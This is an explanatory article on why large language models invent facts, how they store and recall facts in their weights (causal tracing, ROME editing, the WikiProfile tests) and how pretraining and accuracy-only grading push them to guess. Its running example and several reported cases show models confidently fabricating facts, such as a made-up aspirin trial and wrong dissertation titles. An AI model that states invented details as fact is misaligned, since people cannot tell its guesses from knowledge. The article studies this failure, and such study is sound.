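# Confabulation, factual recall and causal understanding in large language models

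## What confabulation, recall and causal understanding mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They can answer questions on almost any subject using what they learned in training, but they occasionally invent details such as a court case, a date of birth or a clinical trial. Engineers call these inventions "hallucinations". Several psychiatrists and some computer scientists prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that certain patients sincerely report.

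A separate dispute is whether the models understand cause and effect. A model can recite that one thing causes another, but critics doubt that it can work out what would happen if somebody changed something, which is what people mainly use causal knowledge for.

Recall, confabulation and causal questions can all come up in a single conversation. Suppose a woman asks a model about aspirin. The model correctly replies that aspirin blocks an enzyme in blood platelets and so makes clots less likely. It adds that a 1994 trial in 4,212 Belgian postal workers found 31% fewer heart attacks among those taking the drug, but no such trial took place. She then asks what would happen if her father, who received a coronary stent two months ago, stopped taking his daily aspirin. The model answers everything in the same fluent English, so she can't tell from the writing which of its claims have any basis.

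### How a language model produces text

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Aspirin lowers the risk of" it might give "heart" a probability of 0.6, "stroke" 0.3 and "blood" 0.1 (these numbers are invented, and a real list has tens of thousands of entries). The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes the probabilities again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product p(first token) × p(second, given the first) × p(third, given the first two) and so on, with no separate term for whether the passage is true.

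The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. In pretraining, the longest stage of training, developers run the model over web pages, books and articles. At each position the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *RLP* (2025), which proposes a variant of this procedure, calls next-token prediction the standard objective and notes that it gives models grammatical and semantic structure that carries over to many other tasks. Knowledge of a subject can also improve the predictions. For example, a model better predicts the word after "aspirin irreversibly inhibits" if its weights hold some pharmacology.

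A freshly pretrained model continues documents and is not much good at answering questions until it has been post-trained. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from curated pairs of prompts and responses (*Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, 2025). *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) puts the number of examples between thousands and millions. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the average score. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) distinguishes two sources for the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. A person who does not look up the Belgian trial may well choose the answer that cites it. In reinforcement learning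 with verifiable rewards, a fixed rule compares the output with a reference answer, which suits arithmetic better than open conversation.

Picking a token from the list of probabilities is called sampling, and users or developers can tune it. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 2, they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Another setting, top-p, keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as are needed to reach a chosen total probability. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) describes a trade-off between predictable text at low temperatures and varied text at high ones. Lowering the temperature does not make a model truthful, because if the most likely continuation is false, a model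 at the lowest setting will produce it nearly every time.

Many current models also generate text before the final answer, a step known as thinking or reasoning. The model can use this text to work through intermediate steps and catch contradictions. It generates the thinking token by token, just as it does the answer, so the thinking can also contain false statements.

This is why true and false statements sound alike. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US government's standards institute, treats invented content as a natural result of the models' design, since the same statistical prediction produces both accurate and inaccurate output. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) adds that pretraining text carries no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so errors there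 disappear as models grow, but arbitrary, rarely mentioned facts follow no pattern. The form of a trial citation (a year, a sample size, a percentage) recurs in thousands of papers, while its particulars recur only in texts about that trial. A model can therefore get the form right with no memory of any such trial, and "1994" will read as naturally as any other year.

### Hallucination, fabrication and confabulation

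Hallucination is the general term for false or unsupported output that a model states as fact. OpenAI reports that its researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of one of them, Adam Kalai. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three different wrong dates when asked for his birthday.

Outside clear cases, researchers use the word "hallucination" loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Elsewhere, the word also covers summaries that depart from their source, reasoning errors, and even answers that openly express doubt.

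Fabrication is a narrower term for specific content, such as a date, a citation or a test result, that a model states as fact with no source or memory behind it. The Belgian trial is an example. In a survey that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% of the researchers preferred "fabrication" to "hallucination".

Confabulation is fabrication that fills a gap without intent to deceive. Much false output does not fit this definition. If a thousand websites gave the wrong dose of aspirin and a model repeated it, the model would be misinformed, which de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) do not count as confabulation in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* Some research groups use the word even more narrowly, and in nearly opposite ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from run to run, while Kim and colleagues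 reserve it for wrong answers that no tested rephrasing corrects.

Critics of the term "hallucination" object that it names a fault of perception. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that a hallucinating patient has a sensory experience with no external cause, whereas a language model has no sensory experiences to mistake for real ones and is making things up. They concede that "confabulation" is less familiar and less evocative. According to Šekrst, "hallucination" came from computer vision, where image generators produced distorted or non-existent objects. De Boer and colleagues would keep the term for speech recognition. Whisper, OpenAI's transcription system, sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke, especially over silence or noise, which somewhat resembles hearing voices. *“Confabulating” instead of “hallucinating” in ChatGPT and generative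 AI errors?*, a post on a University of Nevada faculty site, argues that using "hallucination" for AI errors stigmatises people who really do hallucinate.

### What the word means in the clinic

In the nineteenth century the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff observed that many of his amnesic alcoholic patients gave detailed accounts of events that had never happened. Later clinicians called these accounts confabulations but disagreed about what the word covered. In *Confabulation* (1972), Berlyne complained of psychiatric terms "widely employed, poorly defined and variously interpreted", and defined confabulation as a falsified memory that occurs in clear consciousness alongside an amnesia with a physical cause. He separated "momentary" confabulations, which draw on real memories and come in reply to questions, from "fantastic" ones. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to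 false memory formation*, Michael Kopelman revised the terms in 1987 to distinguish provoked confabulations, which answer a question, from spontaneous ones, which occur without evident prompting. Most clinicians now use his terms.

Schnider (2003) notes in a review of the clinical evidence that healthy people also confabulate when pressed for details of a half-remembered holiday. But spontaneous confabulation follows brain damage, and patients act on it. A 58-year-old woman in hospital after a burst aneurysm was convinced that she was at home and had to feed her baby, although her child was by then over thirty. A patient in Berne admitted that the view from his window did not look like Bordeaux, but insisted, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

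The word "confabulation" is attractive for language models because a patient who confabulates tells a coherent, plausible story with conviction and is not lying. Whether a model's internal state when it fabricates resembles lying is an empirical question with its own literature. De Boer and colleagues favour the comparison, but they place the likeness in behaviour and say that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

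The comparison between confabulating patients and language models has weak points even as a comparison of behaviour. Schnider reports that these patients usually keep their general knowledge but make errors about their recent past, their present situation and their plans, whereas models make errors about general knowledge. A patient might correctly explain what aspirin does but be mistaken about whether she took one this morning.

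Gap-filling is a poor description of many patients as well. In *Forms of confabulation*, Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) tested the idea by asking people with amnesia about things that do not exist, and that no one could therefore remember, such as "Who is princess Lolita?" and "What is a watercove?" Of the 25 patients with a recorded score, 20 invented nothing across fifteen such questions. A tendency to fill gaps was associated with confabulated replies to questions, so the idea has some support. But earlier work by the same group had found that spontaneous confabulators were no more likely than other amnesics to answer questions of this kind. According to Schnider, they fail to suppress real memories that no longer apply, which is why their stories can nearly always be traced to actual events. The chatbot that supplied three dissertation titles fits the gap-filling description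 better than most of these patients do.

Kopelman's two types are also awkward to apply to language models. *The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 conference abstract, measures them by how confident, elaborate and poorly self-monitored an answer is, using 200 answers from a very small model to trivia questions. With thinking on, the model attempted every question, got 17% right and confabulated on 66%; with thinking off, it refused 69% of the time and got 3% right. Distinguishing refusal from invention is useful because an accuracy score alone would hide most of the difference. But every answer responds to a trivia question, so all of them are provoked in the 1987 sense, and Schnider had already objected to later authors mixing traits like elaborateness into the definition. Kopelman's original distinction applies better to the aspirin conversation, where the woman asked what the drug does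 and nobody asked for a trial.

*Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* objects more basically that both "confabulation" and "hallucination" presume an agent with some stance towards the truth. This is a good reason not to treat "confabulation" as an explanation, but it is still a better label than "hallucination" for plausible invention with no evident aim of deceiving.

### Four properties and how to test for them

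Fluency is the easiest property to judge. Any competent reader can tell in seconds whether the aspirin answer is grammatical and well organised. Doing so takes no knowledge of pharmacology, so fluency is nearly useless as a guide to anything else. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on infectious-disease consultation, describes a treatment plan that GPT-3.5 wrote for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis. The plan was detailed and neatly structured, but it recommended starting antiretroviral drugs immediately, which a randomised trial had shown increases deaths. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, but tone is no better a guide for a layperson reading a newer model's plan.

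Truth is judged one statement at a time, by comparing each statement with the facts. A reader can check what aspirin does to platelets in a pharmacology textbook. To show that the Belgian trial doesn't exist, somebody has to search the journals and trial registers and find nothing. A true answer can still be a lucky guess, since a model that picks a birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries.

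Measuring a model's breadth of recall takes many questions across many subjects, including obscure ones, because no single answer can establish it. A model with enormous breadth may still fabricate when it cannot recall a fact.

Causal understanding is the ability to work out what a change would bring about in a case that the training text does not already settle. Aspirin disables the enzyme for the whole life of a platelet, about ten days. If the father stops his tablets, the effect fades over the following week or so as his body makes new platelets, and the risk of a clot in the stent rises. A model that gives this answer is right, but it could be recalling the answer, since patient leaflets often warn against stopping aspirin after a stent. To test for understanding, an examiner has to vary the case and check whether the answer changes as the mechanism implies. For example, the father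 might have a bleeding ulcer, or he might take ibuprofen shortly before each aspirin, which can keep the aspirin from reaching the enzyme.

Medical records would not settle the father's case either. Doctors often stop aspirin in people who are bleeding or about to have surgery, so those who stop may fare badly for reasons unrelated to stopping. What usually happens to people who stopped is a different question from what would happen to this man if he stopped. Structural causal models, a mathematical framework for causes, define the difference precisely.

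Critics of language models say that models state invented details in the same fluent prose as their correct answers, and that models recall facts without understanding causes. These claims need separate evidence because either could be true without the other. A model that declined to answer whenever its memory failed would fabricate nothing, but it might still be unable to reason about a patient unlike any in its training text. A model that understood how drugs, platelets and stents interact might still invent a trial to support sound advice, much as a capable doctor can misremember a reference. A fall in the number of invented citations is therefore no evidence of causal understanding, and a model that correctly forecasts what will happen to the father may still cite trials that don't exist.

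## How a model stores facts and gets them back

When a language model answers without search or documents, it can use only the prompt and its weights. Researchers call the information in the weights parametric knowledge, and they call a question that a model must answer from it a closed-book question. The model has to produce each fact through a series of computations, because the weights contain no table with one row per fact. These computations can fail even when the weights hold all the information needed.

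### Recalling one fact

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, completes it with "Seattle". The model first converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through 48 layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

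The attention part of a layer moves information from earlier positions to later ones. The feed-forward part, often called an MLP, works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes its next-token probabilities from the vector at the final position, here "downtown". That vector starts out with no information about the Space Needle, so the layers have to add the information needed to predict "Seattle".

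In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J recall facts. For each model, they took about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly and disabled parts of the computation to see how this impaired recall.

First, the feed-forward parts of the model's early layers add associations with the subject to the vector at the last token of its name ("Needle"). To inspect these associations, the researchers converted vectors from inside the network into words, treating them as last-layer outputs. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward parts cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention in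 the same way cut it by less than 30%.

The relation, "is in downtown", then reaches the final position. Blocking that position from drawing on the words outside the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%.

In later layers, attention extracts the attribute that the relation specifies. Blocking access to the subject's tokens in these layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. For 68% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention output at the final position had the model's eventual answer as its top word. That word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was selecting it from many candidates. The Space Needle's vector, for example, might favour "tower" and "tourists" as well as "Seattle", and a question about its height would require a different attribute.

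### Where the facts are

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Mor Geva and colleagues had already described feed-forward layers as a memory. A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple function to the result and multiplies that by a second matrix. They treated the first matrix as a set of keys, each of which responds to some pattern in the text, and the second as a set of values. The more strongly a key responds, the more of its value the layer adds to the vector. They conjectured that each value favours the tokens that tend to follow its key's pattern.

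Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers that matter with a method called causal tracing. They ran the model on the Space Needle prompt and recorded every internal vector. They ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. In further runs they kept the noise but restored one vector to its recorded value. The effect of that vector is

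P("Seattle", with noise and one vector restored) − P("Seattle", with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Most of that recovery came through the feed-forward layers, and the team hypothesised that facts are stored in the feed-forward weights of the middle layers.

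They tested the hypothesis by rewriting facts with an editing method called ROME. ROME replaces the feed-forward matrix W of one layer with a new matrix Ŵ such that Ŵk = v, where the key k represents "Space Needle" and the value v makes the model answer "Paris". Among the matrices that satisfy this equation, ROME uses the one that least disturbs the layer's other associations. In a test on 10,000 statements, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the tracing results on a newer model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, where feed-forward layers 3 to 10 matter most.

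The inference that a fact is stored in a particular layer has held up less well than the finding that the layer matters for recalling it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited each at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. Part of the reason may be that ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer but the last, which left little variation to explain. But if an edit succeeds at nearly any layer, its success at layer 6 is poor evidence that the original fact was stored there.

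Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process a subject before the model can answer. They tested 2,000 facts for each of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The subject's vector was usually ready early, around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, which fits the three-step account. Preparing it generally took several layers, sometimes with gaps between them. For about four facts in five, a different and deeper set of layers also worked. They call the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading". They are less sure about the alternative sets of layers, which appeared only when they interfered with the model, because an undisturbed model may never use them.

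Feed-forward layers may not be necessary for storing facts. Geva and colleagues found that in 30% of GPT-2's extraction events, an attention component's own weights contained the pairing of subject and attribute. Allen-Zhu and Li showed, in the capacity experiments described below, that models with no feed-forward layers can store nearly as many facts per weight as ordinary ones. The evidence for the order of events in recall is therefore stronger than the evidence for where particular facts are stored.

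### How much a model can store

Researchers can estimate how much a model can store in total without knowing where it stores each fact. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Because they drew the details at random, they could calculate how much information the biographies contained. For example, a birth date drawn from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years contains log₂(12 × 28 × 200), or about 16 bits.

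When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per weight, across a wide range of sizes and shapes. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per weight. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than the contents of English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a later, higher estimate by Morris and colleagues (2025) of about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style models.

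These figures come from experiments on cleaner text than the web provides. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of worthless text with each part of useful text, the model's capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. When they put a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address might identify a reliable site, capacity fell only by a factor of two.

Repetition alone doesn't make a fact easy to use. In an earlier part of the same series, the two researchers found that models trained on several rewordings of each biography answered questions about the people far better than models trained on one fixed wording. A model that has seen only the fixed wording may be able to recite the biography but fail when asked for the birth date.

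In deployed models, size remains the best predictor of how many obscure facts a model can produce. Li asked 93 models of known size 1,400 questions, and accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of weights. Newer models scored barely higher than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Li's explanation is that a general procedure can be compressed, whereas the founding year of a particular museum can't be worked out from other facts, so it has to take up space in the weights.

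### Encoded facts that a model cannot recall

When a model gets a closed-book question wrong, the fact may be missing from its weights, or the model may have failed to recall it. An accuracy score does not distinguish between the two. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test called WikiProfile to separate them. It has ten questions for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

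One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. Two of the ten questions test encoding, meaning whether the fact is in the weights. In one, the model gets the Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson's name should come and has to continue it. In the other, it gets the same passage with a question at the end. Four more questions come without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, in different wordings, and two give Paterson's name and ask for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

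The researchers collected eight answers to each question from each of 13 models, with and without thinking, for a total of more than four million. A question's grade is

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model encodes a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions, which it always answers without thinking. It knows the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four questions asked without the passage. Combining the two definitions gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for two leading models of the time and for the largest and smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models (27 billion and 1 billion weights).

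| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

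The Gemini-3 models and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they encoded but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts, and with thinking they still missed 11–12%. For GPT-5, recall failures outnumbered encoding failures by three to one. When models failed, they seldom declined to answer, although the prompt had asked for short replies containing only the answer.

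Between the Gemma models with 1 billion and 27 billion weights, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, because a model that stores more facts has more that it can fail to retrieve. Limited capacity is probably not the only reason the largest Gemma still lacked 23% of these facts. At 2 bits per weight, it could hold 54 billion bits, several times Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Its training text also contained much else, and many of the facts may have appeared there too rarely for the model to store them.

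Popularity affected recall far more than encoding. The researchers compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the unpopular ones, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the unpopular ones, a gap of 21 points. For this range of subjects, the models had usually encoded even the unpopular facts, whereas earlier researchers had mostly attributed errors on little-known subjects to missing knowledge.

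### Reversed questions

Models are often worse at recalling a fact in the reverse of the order in which they learned it. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" may be unable to complete "B is" with A. For example, a model might correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. One explanation is that training on "A is B" creates no link from B to A.

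Calderon and colleagues found the reversal curse in 12 of their 13 models. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% in the forward direction and 74% in reverse. But the difference shrank or vanished when the researchers offered four possible answers, and nine models found the reversed multiple-choice questions easier. If the models had no link from the Boardwalk to Oasis, they should have struggled with the multiple-choice questions too. The researchers conclude that the link exists and that models can recognise an answer they can't produce.

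The three-step account of recall makes this plausible. Early layers enrich whichever subject is in the question. To answer the forward question, the model has to retrieve "Boardwalk" as one of many associations with "Oasis". The reversed question requires it to retrieve "Oasis" from "Boardwalk", and text that always names the band first provides little training for that. When "Oasis" is already among the options, the model only has to match the two names.

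Multiple choice is a lenient test, though, because a model can sometimes rule out three bands using clues such as the decade or the city, without any memory of the gig. The results are good evidence that some backward links exist, but weaker evidence that they are as strong as the forward ones.

The researchers compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's phrasing with more conversational versions and found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests. Direction and popularity mattered much more. Because the researchers tried only two wordings per question, they may have missed errors that a less obvious phrasing would correct.

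### Why thinking helps

Thinking before answering can help a model recall facts, even for a question like "Where did Oasis play their first show?", which has no intermediate steps to work through. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly, and fewer than 20% of the facts they did not encode. This suggests that thinking mostly retrieves what is already in the weights. It also helped most where direct recall was weakest, reducing GPT-5's gap between forward and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

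Calderon and colleagues checked whether thinking just makes answers more varied, so that one of eight is more likely to be right by luck. The models trained to think became more consistently right, which extra variety can't explain. The Gemma models have no such training, and the researchers prompted them to reason step by step instead. Those models did become more erratic, and were more likely to get a question right at least once but less likely to get it right nearly every time.

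Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, identified two ways in which thinking aids recall. One is that it gives the model more computation before it must answer. To test this, they replaced the thinking of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, was 20.6% without thinking, 26.2% with this filler and 27.9% with ordinary thinking. Filler therefore accounted for most of the gain on single answers, though it never fully matched real thinking when the model had many attempts. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered and not just the switch into thinking mode. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made results worse.

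The other way is priming, in which the model writes down related facts that make the answer easier to recall. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off, Gemini-2.5-Flash named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off again and gave the model the list from its own thinking, without the statement that identified the tenth king. It still answered correctly, while meaningless text of similar length did not help. Across both of their question sets, short lists of related facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

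The model may invent the related facts too. The researchers used a search-equipped model to check every fact in the thinking text. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was wrong. On EntityQuestions, which has simpler template questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The difference remained but was much smaller. Some of the remaining difference may be a statistical artefact, because the researchers estimated success rates from as few as ten attempts, and noise in those estimates flattens a fitted line even if false facts do no harm.

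Developers mostly train models to reason about mathematics and code, which may leave some of reasoning's benefit for factual recall unused. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tests four such models on trivia and finds that, by default, they do not reason about factual questions as well as they can. Telling them to think step by step helps, though they do not need this instruction in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on factual questions also improved their recall.

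### Whether most errors are failures of access

Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is the main bottleneck for factual accuracy in leading models. Their evidence is strong for the facts they tested, but the size of the effect depends partly on their definitions. They count a fact as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two questions when given a passage of about 100 words. They count it as known only if the model succeeds on all four questions without the passage. A fact that the model can produce in one direction but not the other therefore counts as a recall failure. On forward questions alone, GPT-5 missed about 17% of the facts it encoded, compared with more than a third under the full definition. The passage may also help a model guess. The researchers tried to remove guessable facts, but any that remained would make encoding look more complete than it is.

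The choice of facts matters more, because even the least-viewed fifth of these pages are Wikipedia articles with opening sections of at least 50 words, and other websites copy and paraphrase Wikipedia extensively. The researchers warn that the findings may not carry over to other sources. People also ask models about local companies, minor court cases and scientists with few citations, and some of these facts may appear only once in the training text.

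Li's questions cover even more obscure facts. They fall into seven tiers of difficulty, and some in the hardest tier require naming a little-known computer scientist's field and one of their papers, systems, institutions or co-authors. On that tier, the typical model scored about 8% and the best between 22% and 28%. Li compared 30 models with and without thinking. Thinking helped most on the middle tiers and not at all on the hardest. This suggests that the weights don't hold most of the facts in the hardest tier, because thinking should otherwise have recovered some of them, as it did on WikiProfile.

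This evidence is indirect, because Li did not test whether the models had encoded the facts. The last tier also contains only questions that all six of Li's reference models got wrong, so the answer key may be wrong for some of them. Thinking made several models more likely to refuse, which could hide a small gain in recall. Still, the most likely reading is that models miss prominent facts mainly because they fail to retrieve them, and obscure facts mainly because they never stored them. The point at which the main cause changes is unknown, but it presumably shifts towards more obscure facts as models grow.

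Thinking and better post-training can help a model recall a fact that is in its weights, but a missing fact has to come from a larger model, more training text or a search engine. The Belgian aspirin trial never took place, so none of these would supply its details.

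## Why training produces invented facts and rewards guessing

A model with no memory of a Belgian aspirin trial could leave it out or indicate that it has no record of one, but models often invent something instead. The computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave a statistical explanation in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which showed that pretraining can push a model towards falsehoods even if every sentence it learns from is true. With two colleagues, they extended the argument to finished chatbots in a preprint that OpenAI released in September 2025. *Nature* published the revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in April 2026.

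### How judging statements relates to generating them

Kalai and colleagues start from the task of labelling statements as valid or invalid. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can use it for this. They look up the probability that the model gives to a statement, and label the statement valid if the probability exceeds a cutoff. A model that generated all valid statements and no invalid ones would make a perfect classifier, so a classifier that makes many mistakes points to a fault in what the model generates. The researchers prove that

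err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the set of valid texts, and E is the set of plausible texts that contain an error. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- err is the probability that a text from the model belongs to E.
- err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the classifier's error rate on a test. Half the test consists of valid texts, as common as they are in the source of the training text, and half consists of random picks from E. The cutoff is 1/|E|.
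- δ is a mismatch between the model and the source of its training text. It is the difference between the total probability that each gives to the texts above the cutoff.

Suppose a source of text mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, but the training sample includes only 800 of them (these numbers are invented). The model has memorised those 800. It devotes 20% of its output to the other 200 people, as the source does, and spreads their birthdays evenly over 365 dates. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model gives each of its guesses a probability of 1/365,000, just below the cutoff of 1/364,000. The classifier therefore rejects all the false statements, but also the 200 true ones about people the model has not memorised, which make up a tenth of its test. Here δ is zero, so the model must err at least 2 × 0.1 − 1/364, or 19.7%, of the time. Its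 actual error rate is 19.9%.

The proof treats false statements that the classifier accepts separately from true ones that it rejects. The model generates each accepted false statement with a probability above 1/|E|, but that statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, which explains the factor of two. If the classifier rejects true statements, the model has given too little probability to things that people write. When δ is small, the missing probability must lie on other statements below the cutoff. True statements can hold at most |V|/|E| of it, so the rest falls on false ones.

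A model could avoid these errors by replying "I don't know" about the 200 unfamiliar people. But the training text in the example contains no such replies, so δ would rise to 0.2 and the inequality would no longer guarantee any errors. Pretraining discourages these replies because it tends to keep δ small. If δ is large, scaling the probabilities of all texts above the cutoff up or down would improve the model's predictions of its training text, and an algorithm that minimises prediction error will tend to make that adjustment.

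The inequality is the same in the preprint and in *Nature*, apart from its numbering and one letter of notation. Both versions also cover models that answer prompts, replacing |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt.

The argument applies to any error that a classifier would make, including errors about things that follow a rule. In OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives text as tokens rather than letters, so it is poorly suited to counting letters even when it isn't missing any facts. A better model can avoid this kind of error. DeepSeek-R1, which thinks before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

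### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala illustrate arbitrary facts with a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. They see no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong when those facts follow from rules, such as 572 being less than 120,523.

To predict how often a model will go wrong on arbitrary facts, one needs to know how many of those facts are missing from its training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate such quantities, which I. J. Good published in 1953. In a sample of N items, such as N mentions of birthdays, the share that appear exactly once is roughly the probability that the next item will be one not yet seen. This probability is called the missing mass. The estimate works because if one item is removed at random and treated as the next to arrive, it is new to the remaining sample only if it had appeared exactly once.

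Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate:

sr = (questions that the training data answer exactly once) / N

The singleton rate is a share of the N training examples, not of the people they mention. If eight of ten examples give Einstein's birthday and the other two each give a different person's, the singleton rate is 2/10, even though two of the three people appear only once. The often quoted rule that a base model (one fresh from pretraining) should err on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% of them appear once is therefore about mentions. It also assumes that users ask about each person in proportion to how often the training text mentions them.

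With probability of at least 99%, the error rate on arbitrary facts satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 in the case of birthdays. With a billion training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so a model with no mismatch must err at least 18.9% of the time. With only a million examples the guarantee drops to about 8%. The 20% rule is thus an approximation that holds for very large training sets.

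The proof relies on a model having no information about answers it never saw. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* therefore treats those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. No classifier can then do better than a coin toss on them, and the inequality converts the classifier's error rate into a minimum rate of false statements. The supplement also describes a simple learner that comes close to this minimum. It memorises every answer it has seen, says "I don't know" as often as that response appears in the training data, and otherwise guesses at random. Its error rate is slightly below the singleton rate plus 13/√N, so no proof under the same assumptions could establish a much higher minimum.

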